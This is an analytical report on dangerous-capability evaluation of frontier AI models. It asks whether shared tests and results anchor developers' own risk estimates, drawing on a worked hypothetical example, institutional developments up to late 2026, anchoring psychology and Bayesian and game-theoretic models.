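# Do shared dangerous-capability evaluations anchor AI developers' own safety judgements?

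## What is a shared dangerous-capability evaluation, and who publishes one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests before a release and often during training. Many of these companies have also published a safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and to decisions on training and release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined them later, and twelve had published theirs when METR made its count.

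A shared evaluation is a test, protocol, threshold or published result that several developers use or can see. If every company uses private tests, nobody outside can compare the scores, and a small developer without a virologist or a malware analyst on its staff may write poor tests. But a shared evaluation also gives developers a baseline for judging their own models, and people sometimes give a baseline more weight than the information it carries warrants, an error called anchoring. For example, a team with private reasons to worry about its model might relax because the model passed the shared test, while another team might impose heavy restrictions because of a shared warning that does not fit its product.

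No known study directly measures whether shared evaluations anchor AI developers. Any answer has to rely on what developers publish and do, and on inference. This section starts with the steps between a test and a decision, because a shared evaluation takes over only some of them.

### From a threat scenario to a release decision

Suppose a developer, Northgate, has trained a model, Kestrel, that writes and runs software well. Northgate's safety team wants to know whether Kestrel would help criminals attack computer networks. (The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.)

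The team starts with a threat scenario, a short account of who attacks whom, by what means and with what damage. It picks a gang of five people with ordinary programming skills who want to shut down a regional hospital network and demand a ransom. The choice of attacker is already a judgement. An intelligence service would be more dangerous but might gain little from Kestrel, since it employs experts. A bored teenager might gain a lot and still fail to finish the job. The team must also guess what holds such a gang back today, because the test should measure that obstacle. If the obstacle is moving between machines undetected, a test of breaking into the network would miss the danger.

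Northgate's engineers then build a test of 40 tasks. Thirty-nine are short puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a program. The last is a simulated network of twelve machines, where Kestrel starts with access to one machine and must reach a file on another. This task is easier than a real attack on the hospital because nobody defends the simulated network, but harder because the test allows no human help, while a real gang could step in when Kestrel got stuck. The engineers have to judge how far success in the simulation carries over to the hospital, and two competent teams could reach different judgements.

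Then the team runs the test. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do. With a plain prompt, a command line and one attempt per task, Kestrel solves 9 of the 40 tasks, partly because it refuses several as harmful. The engineers then train a copy that does not refuse, give it better tools and allow it ten attempts per task, and this copy solves 22.

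Repeated attempts alone can move a score a long way. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 10% to about 65%. The higher figure is right if the gang can try ten times unnoticed and can tell which attempt worked. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the 10% figure is closer to the truth. The engineers also can never prove that they have tried hard enough, since a more skilled tester might get the same model to complete 30 tasks. Outside reviewers treat elicitation as something a company can do well or badly. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a non-profit grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in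 its tests of autonomous research and of scheming.

Northgate now has to interpret Kestrel's score of 22 out of 40, or 55%. Forty tasks are a small sample. If they represent a wide range of similar tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or about 15 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 70%. The score also doesn't show which kinds of task Kestrel solved. It solved 21 short puzzles and got through the twelve-machine network once in ten tries. That one success is probably better evidence about the hospital than all the puzzles together, yet it counts for one fortieth of the score.

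Northgate then compares the score with its capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The framework describes this threshold in words, as a model that gives a low-skilled group substantial help with an attack on essential services, so someone has to decide what percentage corresponds to it. The safety team had agreed beforehand to treat 50% of the tasks as a warning sign, but the score's margin of error includes 50%, and the framework does not say who decides in such a case. Real frameworks have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, and the thresholds also differ between developers.

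Suppose Northgate's managers decide Kestrel has crossed the threshold. They then need safeguards, the measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. They train Kestrel to refuse attack requests, add a classifier (a second model that screens users' requests and Kestrel's answers), check customers' identities, and tighten security around the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model, which a thief could copy). Then they pay outside hackers to get past these safeguards, and the hackers succeed in 30 hours. Whether that is good enough depends on how patient the gang is and how fast Northgate's staff would notice the account and close it, neither of which the exercise measured.

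Finally, Northgate decides the release conditions, which cover who can use the model, in what form, with which tools and under which safeguards. It can sell access to everyone, restrict it to vetted security firms, publish the weights for anyone to download, or hold Kestrel back. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the classifier or the identity checks, so a score that was tolerable for a monitored service may be intolerable for a download. Northgate also considers marginal risk, which is the risk Kestrel adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, and the good that hospital defenders might do with the same skills. Northgate's local judgement is the conclusion it reaches about its own model under its own release conditions.

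### Four things that developers can share

An outside body could take over several pieces of this work, and it matters which.

It could supply the *test items*, the 40 tasks themselves. One example is Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions that researchers released in 2024. Shared items determine the test step and part of the threat scenario, because whoever wrote the tasks had some attacker and some obstacle in mind. Each developer still handles elicitation, so two companies can report very different scores on identical tasks for reasons unrelated to their models, just as Kestrel scored 9 under one set-up and 22 under another.

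A *measurement protocol* deals with that problem. It sets rules for elicitation and scoring: which tools the model gets, how many attempts it can make, how much computing power it can use, how to handle refusals, and how to count partial success. Scores under the same protocol are comparable, but they can all be too low. For example, if the protocol allows one attempt and real attackers make ten, every developer underestimates what its model can do.

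A shared *threshold* sets the score or capability description that triggers stronger safeguards. It can serve as a minimum requirement that every developer accepts and any developer may make stricter. A numerical threshold is of little use without a testing protocol, since a company could stay below a 50% threshold by testing lazily.

The fourth item is a *finished result*, such as a government institute's report that Kestrel solved 22 of the 40 tasks. The scenario, items, elicitation and scoring are already settled, so a reader who relies on the number accepts all of those choices, whether or not the publisher spelled them out. The result enters Northgate's judgement at the scoring stage, while a rival with a similar model uses it much later, in its release decision, as a fact about what is already on the market. A published result therefore probably has the widest reach of anything on this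 list, and it is also the easiest to take out of context.

None of this shows how strong Northgate's safeguards are or on what terms it sells Kestrel. An outside body could also test the safeguards, but its result would apply only to the product it tested, because the rival's product will have different customers and controls.

### Who publishes shared evaluations

The oldest industry body in the field is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a note on the launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists the forum's objectives as advancing safety research, identifying and promoting best practices, and sharing knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and others. To join, a company has to develop and deploy frontier models,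 show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint work, so the members are the same companies whose models the tests evaluate.

The Forum has so far published mainly documents about testing. It began with preliminary taxonomies, which sort safety evaluations into named types, first for evaluations before release in general and then for biological risks. In 2025 it followed these with technical reports on capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessment. Of the four shareable things, these reports are closest to a measurement protocol, though a loose one. They describe how and why member companies test, but leave the choice of tasks, budgets and cut-off scores to each company. Someone at Northgate could use them to check whether the team had forgotten a type of test, but not to find out whether 55% is a high score.

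Governments have gone further by publishing finished results. In November 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December 2024 they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both covered biological and cyber capabilities as well as software and AI development. The developers gave the institutes access to test the models before release, and every other developer could read the published findings.

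A wider group of institutes has also tested models together. In a pilot exercise that the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led in late 2024, institutes from several countries tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, false statements about texts it was given, and performance in several languages. None of these is a dangerous capability. The institutes wanted to learn how teams in different countries could get consistent results, which is the purpose of a protocol. A later round in 2025 tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and included cybersecurity. People who cite "joint government testing" as a common safety baseline sometimes confuse these exercises with the American and British evaluations of 2024, but only the latter tested a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its release.

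Government testing also depends on offices that can change or shrink. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026, and the centre had no permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). This affects whether developers can count on consistently getting comparable results from one model generation to the next, though it isn't evidence that the centre's tests are poor.

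The AI Evaluator Forum is an organisation of independent testers whose members include METR and Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI behaviour. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the access an outside tester needs, its independence from the company under test, and how openly it can report. A developer has better reason to trust a result from an evaluation that met this standard. But AEF-1 does not supply test items or a threshold, so two evaluators could both satisfy it while testing for quite different things.

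In 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a more centralised design in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They thought the existing arrangements suffered from too narrow a range of evaluators, poor allocation of effort and perverse incentives. Their consortium of AI developers and outside risk evaluators would coordinate evaluations and help manage the response to them, including the policies under which companies tie further development to test results. Coordinating the response as well as the evaluations would go well beyond anything the Frontier Model Forum or the AI Evaluator Forum does, but nobody has built the consortium in that form.

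### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The closest thing to a shared evaluation now in preparation is a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares memos that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published within five weeks of one another. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power Washington should hold.

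Nine days later, The Information reported the details in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work on the record. The name, date and functions come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified them.

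Li Jia's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, draws on the same report and gives the fullest list of SAFA's functions. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model is deployed. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories are to carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. It would also write the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation.

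The planners had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself, which matters more for anchoring than this list does. CAISI already does some testing. Li Jia reports that some members of the working group thought CAISI's resources too small for what frontier models will need, and that others' views and the division of labour between the two bodies were unclear. If SAFA only sets rules for testing, it will produce protocols, and each developer will still interpret its own results. If SAFA runs the tests, it will produce finished results that already reflect all the choices made in reaching them.

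SAFA's membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to fall under the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A baseline designed around three companies that mostly sell access to monitored services might suit an open-weight developer badly, for the reasons Northgate encountered at the release step, but this is an inference about a body that does not exist yet. SAFA's enforcement powers are also undefined, and people outside the three companies dispute whether those companies should be writing the standards. No report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026.

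### What exists and what is only planned

Some of the other plans around SAFA are less finished than they sound. Six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, and that the signatories will develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody had explained how enforcement would work. The standards are still to come, as are the Appia Foundation's specifications, which are meant to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

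The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with large AI companies, has firmer dates. At a meeting on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are internal to each company, and the shared timetable does not give the six a common score to compare a model with. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. An embedded evaluator can examine all of a developer's reasoning, from scenario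 to release, but one company's arrangement does not set a baseline for the others.

As of early December 2026, a developer can use public test items and read some finished results from government institutes and other outside testers. It can also consult the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for outside testing, which cover parts of a full measurement protocol. There are plans for an industry-wide protocol with fixed rules for elicitation, a capability threshold that binds every developer, and a standing industry body to certify the results, but none of these exists yet.

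## How can anchoring be told apart from justified learning?

A developer that changes its own risk estimate after reading a government institute's findings may be right to do so, because the findings contain information. Anchoring is only the part of the change that the information doesn't justify. To detect it, an observer has to know both how far the estimate moved and how far it should have moved. Psychologists have often simplified this by showing people numbers that carry no information, so the estimate shouldn't move and any movement is bias.

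### The classic experiments

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the exact percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, according to Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the effect.

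Few people have firm views about United Nations membership, so Plous tried the method on the risk of nuclear war, which his respondents had thought about and cared about. Between January 1985 and May 1987 he surveyed more than 2,000 people. He first asked some whether the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, asked others the same question about 90% or 99%, and gave a control group no number. People who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the control group, and those who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues did not seem to protect people from this effect.

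Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) tested professionals. They let dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spend twenty minutes in a house and gave each agent a ten-page packet with recent sales nearby and the other usual information. The packets differed only in the listing price, the price at which the seller advertises the house. For a house with an official appraisal of $135,000, which the agents did not see, their average answers were:

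| Listing price in the packet | Selling price the agents recommended | Lowest offer they would accept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

When the listing price was $30,000 higher, agents recommended a selling price about $13,200 higher. Three quarters of that increase came between the two lowest listing prices. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Still, this is weaker evidence of bias than the wheel experiment. Sellers usually have some reason for their asking price, and the agents did not know that researchers had altered it, so a sensible agent could have given it some weight.

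*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether numbers presented as random still influence lawyers' sentencing decisions. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear notice that the number was random. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. In both experiments the higher demand led to higher sentences (Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*), even though 79% of the dice-throwers called the number irrelevant to their decision. A second-hand account on the news site interest.co.nz puts the average sentence in the dice experiment at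 eight months after the higher demand and five after the lower.

Across this group's studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their sentences. In an earlier experiment, trial judges' sentences differed by almost eight months depending on whether the prosecutor demanded 34 or 12 months, even though a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor, according to the teaching guide *Anchoring effect*.

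### Where the effect shrinks or fails

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. Many Labs 1, in which dozens of laboratories re-ran well-known experiments, found the effect in all four of its anchoring questions. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) lists these questions as the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day.

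The largest summary is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects. It finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one setting. The effect is weaker or absent when the number comes from a random source, when the number measures something other than the quantity being estimated, and when researchers pay people for accuracy or train them against the bias. The weaker effect for random numbers suggests that people partly distinguish between useful and useless anchors, as they should.

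The evidence for anchoring is weakest when people merely happen to see a number. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that this effect does not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020. If so, a rival's score in a headline probably has little effect by itself. But a safety framework makes its users compare numbers. Northgate's staff have to say whether Kestrel's 55% is above or below the 50% warning level, which is the same higher-or-lower question that Tversky and Kahneman asked about the wheel.

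Researchers have also not found a dependable way to tell which people are prone to anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tasks measure a person's susceptibility very unreliably. A company therefore can't screen its risk committee for members who resist anchoring.

### Why a number pulls an estimate

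Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust it, but stop too early. Their participants did this even when they had produced the starting point themselves. One group of school students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and another had the same time for 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

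Insufficient adjustment does not easily explain why people are influenced by plausible anchors that come from someone else, since they have no obvious reason to adjust a number that already seems reasonable. Englich cites evidence that insufficient adjustment contributes to anchoring only when people generate the anchor themselves and know it is wrong. A more recent test, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

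The main rival explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether the answer might be 65% thinks of facts that would fit a high number, and those facts are still in mind when she makes her own estimate. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) recounts an experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler that supports this. An anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin moved estimates of its height but had much less influence on estimates of its width. If the number alone had caused the effect, the width estimates should have moved just as much.

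People sometimes take the number as a hint because they assume nobody would mention it without a reason. Experiments can rule this out by picking the number with a wheel or dice, but specialists publish a shared evaluation because they think it informative, and they may well be right. Some of its influence on Northgate would then be ordinary trust in experts, and selective recall could add further influence that isn't justified. For example, after reading a low shared result, the engineers might remember Kestrel's nine failures on the simulated network more readily than its one success.

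### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), devised a way to measure the pull. They first asked 53 students to estimate 15 uncertain quantities without any anchor, a sample size that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) gives along with the rest of the design. For each quantity they took a low anchor from the 15th percentile of these estimates and a high anchor from the 85th, so that both were extreme but believable. Another 103 students then compared each quantity with an anchor before estimating it. The anchoring index is

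(median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. For the Tucson house, using average recommended selling prices instead of medians, it is about 0.44. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49, and a later study of estate agents, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports 67%.

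*Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, found an average anchoring index of 0.61. Its anchors were hints that usually contained true information about past values of the quantity people had to predict. The participants may have been more biased than Jacowitz and Kahneman's students, or they may have learned something from the hints. The index can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how far people's estimates moved.

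### How far the estimate should move

Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence, supplies the missing benchmark. Suppose two estimates of the same quantity are unbiased and their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The best combination is then an average in which each estimate's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation. If *o* is the standard deviation of a developer's own estimate and *s* that of the shared one, the shared estimate should get the weight

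*w* = (1/*s*²) / (1/*o*² + 1/*s*²).

Suppose Northgate puts Kestrel's risk at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A shared evaluation puts it at 20, with a standard deviation of 20. The inverse variances are 1/100 and 1/400, so Northgate's result warrants a weight of 0.8 and the shared result a weight of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52.

If Northgate instead settles on 40, it has given the shared result a weight of 0.5. If the standard deviations are right, eight points of its twenty-point move were justified learning and the other twelve were anchoring. Those twelve points could also change the decision. If Northgate's framework requires stronger safeguards above 50, an estimate of 52 would trigger them but an estimate of 40 would not.

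The same example shows why the index alone does not prove bias. If two perfectly rational copies of Northgate each start with their own estimate of 60, and one sees a shared result of 20 while the other sees 80, they end at 52 and 64. Their anchoring index is 12/60, or 0.2, which is the weight the evidence warrants. Only the part of an index above the warranted weight is bias. A wheel of fortune warrants no weight, so the whole 0.36 is bias.

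A developer can also move too little. If Northgate reads the shared result and moves only to 58, it has used a weight of 0.05 and ignored most of what it could have learned. Researchers who look only for anchoring would miss this error, and I'd guess a company proud of its own testing is quite prone to it.

In a real case, people would mostly argue about the standard deviations. Northgate could defend its 40 by saying that the shared test was as precise as its own, with a standard deviation of 10, which would make a weight of 0.5 correct. An outsider can't work out the right standard deviation from the number of tasks, because the margin of error on Kestrel's score doesn't account for weak elicitation or for the differences between a simulated network and a hospital.

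If the shared evaluation tested a different model, Northgate has to add its uncertainty about how much the two models differ to the shared result's variance. If that difference has a standard deviation of 15, the variance rises from 400 to 625, the shared result's warranted weight falls to about 0.14, and the combined estimate becomes roughly 54.5.

Averaging is also wrong if the two tests measured different things. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, independent estimates of the same quantity would differ by 40 points or more only about 7% of the time, so Northgate should look for an explanation before averaging the results. Perhaps the outside testers used a plain prompt and counted refusals as failures, while Northgate tested a copy that does not refuse. The low result would then mostly reflect the refusals, and the higher one would better indicate the risk from a gang that could get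 around them.

### When the two tests overlap

The benchmark so far assumes that errors in the two tests are independent, but developers and outside testers often use the same public test items. If 30 of Northgate's 40 tasks also appear in the shared test, a badly written task among those 30 can distort both results. The shared result then contains less new information than it seems to.

Statisticians express this overlap as a correlation *r* between the errors, and the warranted weight becomes

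*w* = (*o*² − *r*·*o*·*s*) / (*o*² + *s*² − 2·*r*·*o*·*s*).

With Northgate's numbers, a correlation of 0.25 cuts the weight from 0.2 to 0.125, and the combined estimate rises from 52 to 55. At a correlation of 0.5 the weight is zero and Northgate should stay at 60. That may look drastic for a moderate correlation, but with these standard deviations it describes a shared test that repeats every error of Northgate's own test and adds further errors of its own. Such a test can't improve on what Northgate already has. (Above 0.5 the formula gives a negative weight, which I doubt any team knows its error correlations well enough to use.)

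When two tests are equally precise, each deserves half the weight however much they overlap, but the overlap limits how confident the developer should become. If both have a standard deviation of 10 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 7. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 9.5, hardly better than one test. A team that treats agreement between two tests this closely correlated as strong confirmation will be overconfident, even if its estimate is right.

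Overlap can also arise in a team's judgement. Suppose Northgate's team reads the shared result first, unknowingly lowers its estimate from 60 to 52 in response, and records 52 as an independent finding. When the team later combines 52 with the shared result, giving the shared result its proper weight of 0.2, it gets 45.6. Every step in the written calculation looks correct, but the team has counted the shared result twice.

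### From people guessing to committees deciding

The anchoring experiments apply to developers in some respects. Dangerous-capability evaluations leave much uncertainty, frameworks require people to compare a score with a threshold, and expertise did not protect estate agents or judges from anchoring. Expertise does change how people respond to very precise anchors, which pull amateurs harder but can backfire with experts, according to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*. Caps on damages are meant to restrain courts, but they work as anchors, according to Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal decisions. A shared capability threshold might likewise draw estimates towards itself, although nobody has shown this for AI developers.

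The largest gap is between estimating a number and choosing what to do. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' judgements of how likely an illness was, but their treatment choices did not differ between the low and high anchors. A release decision resembles a treatment choice in this respect. If Northgate would restrict Kestrel at any estimate above 30, a drop from 52 to 40 would not change its decision. Frameworks with numerical thresholds weaken this protection against anchoring because they tie the decision directly to the estimate. The study also found that making doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the bias.

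The time and evidence people have may also affect how strongly they anchor. A participant in an anchoring experiment typically answers alone within minutes, while a safety team may spend weeks with detailed results. Perhaps the closest test of such work is *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with researchers who review scientific papers. Some reviewers scored a flawed version of a paper and then a corrected version, while others saw only the corrected one. The trial found no significant evidence that the reviewers' low first scores held down their revised ones. However, the anchor was the reviewers' own earlier score, not an outside authority's result.

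Averaging a committee's estimates can cancel out its members' separate mistakes, but not a bias they all share. If nine members all read the institute's 20 before they think about Kestrel, their average will contain the same bias as a typical member's estimate. It would help more to have a later body look at the case afresh. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied advisory sentencing guidelines in Maryland, where about one in ten recommended sentences contained a calculation error. Judges' sentences partly followed the mistaken recommendations. The researchers found, more tentatively, that parole boards later counteracted the guidelines' remaining influence. The judges presumably did not know about the errors, so the study shows that an official number influenced them, but not that they were unreasonable to trust it.

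### What anchoring in a developer would look like

The most direct evidence would be two estimates from the developer, one recorded before it sees the shared result and one after. Both need a stated standard deviation, and the developer should note any new evidence that arrived in between. An observer can then calculate the weight the developer gave the shared result and compare it with the warranted weight. The developer has to write down the first estimate at the time, because a team's later memory of what it used to think is not reliable enough. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors distort even people's judgements of their own recent behaviour.

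It also helps to record the range of values a developer finds plausible. Lee and Morewedge (2021) distinguish uncertainty, which is the width of this range, from anchoring, which is the failure to move far enough from the end nearest the anchor. Suppose Northgate reads the shared result of 20, considers anything from 30 to 70 plausible, and reports 40. Its estimate is a quarter of the way up its range. Unless Northgate has a reason to think the lower values are more likely, this suggests that the shared result pulled its estimate down.

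Other signs don't require an estimate from before the result came out:

- The developer keeps the same estimate when the shared result turns out to be less reliable. If the standard deviation of the shared 20 rises from 20 to 40, the warranted weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, and Northgate should move from 52 to between 57 and 58.
- The estimate does not recover after a retraction. If the institute withdraws its result because of a scoring error and nothing else has changed, Northgate should return to 60.
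- The order of reading matters. Two teams that end up with identical evidence should reach similar estimates, whether they saw the shared result first or last.
- Developers with different evidence converge too much. If two developers start at 60 and 30 and both give a shared result of 20 a weight of 0.2, the gap between them should shrink from 30 points to 24. If it shrinks to 15, they have both used a weight of 0.5.
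- Engineers keep testing when their score disagrees with the shared one and stop when it agrees. Each test might be sound, but the stopping rule would push the final score towards the baseline. Logs of elicitation hours could reveal this.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Two developers may converge because both hired the same expert, and a team may test longer after a disagreement because disagreements often do indicate mistakes. A single case would therefore prove little, and a pattern over many models would be more convincing. Even with a clean pair of written estimates, a reader can't tell whether a team has come to believe 40 or writes 40 because its company would rather match the official number.

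## Why might a developer follow a shared result against its own evidence?

A company can have sound reasons to match an official number that it doesn't believe. Customers, regulators and courts compare developers with one another, and a developer that reports a different number may be worse off even when its own estimate is better. Economists have studied this kind of conformity for decades without assuming that anyone reasons badly. Their models mostly concern investors, central banks and shoppers, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

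### Wanting to be right and close to the others

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) builds on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. In the paper's model, many actors each choose a number. An actor loses more the further its number is from the truth, and it also loses if its number is further than average from everyone else's. Each actor puts weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on being close to the others (the coordination motive) and 1 − *r* on being right.

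Everyone sees one public signal about the truth, and each actor has a private signal that nobody else sees. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision means inverse variance. An actor does best by choosing

(1 − *r*) × (its estimate of the truth) + *r* × (its estimate of the average choice).

When everyone does this, each actor gives the public signal the weight

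α / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

If *r* is 0, the weight on the shared result is the ordinary Bayesian weight. This is 0.2 when α = 1 and β = 4, the ratio between the shared test and Northgate's own. At *r* = 0.75, the weight rises to 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.5. Northgate would then report 40 while still believing 52, so an observer who sees a weight of 0.5 can't tell from that alone whether the company is biased or strategic.

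The shared result gets extra weight when developers guess what others think. Northgate's estimate of the truth puts a weight of 0.8 on its own test. It can't see its rivals' tests, but it expects them to combine theirs with the shared result in the same way. Its guess of their average estimate therefore puts only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on its own test and 0.36 on the shared result. When it guesses what the rivals think about one another's estimates, the weight on its own test falls to about 0.51. Each further step brings the guess closer to the shared result, which is the only number that all the developers know they have all seen.

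Confidential forecasts might help to separate strategy from bias, because a company gains nothing by matching its rivals in a forecast that no outsider will read. If Northgate's staff write 52 in a confidential forecast and 40 in the published report, they are probably matching their rivals deliberately. If they write 40 in both, anchoring is more likely.

Nobody appears to have estimated *r* for AI developers. It could be high where customers compare safety reports side by side, and low for a product without close rivals. Some companies may gain by differing, for example by marketing themselves as the most careful developer. Morris and Shin find that actors with a motive to differ rely too heavily on their private signals. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds that when actors gain from moving together, their actions respond more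 strongly to public information and the whole economy becomes more volatile. A revision to a shared evaluation might likewise change many release decisions at once.

### When a better shared test makes things worse

Morris and Shin also ask whether more precise public information leaves the group better off. They measure welfare by how close the actors' choices are to the truth on average, because in the contest to be near the others one actor's gain is another's loss. Better public information lowers welfare when

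β/α > 1 / ((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)),

which can happen only if *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.75 the right-hand side is 1 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 8, so the private signals have to be more than eight times as precise as the public one. Under those conditions, a small improvement in the public signal leads everyone to rely on it more than the improvement justifies, and they all repeat whatever errors remain in it.

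Svensson (2006), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is never below eight, and at *r* = 5/8 or 7/8 it is 10⅔. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any private firm does, so Svensson considers it extremely unlikely that their information is eight times as noisy as a firm's. He therefore reads the model as an argument for openness.

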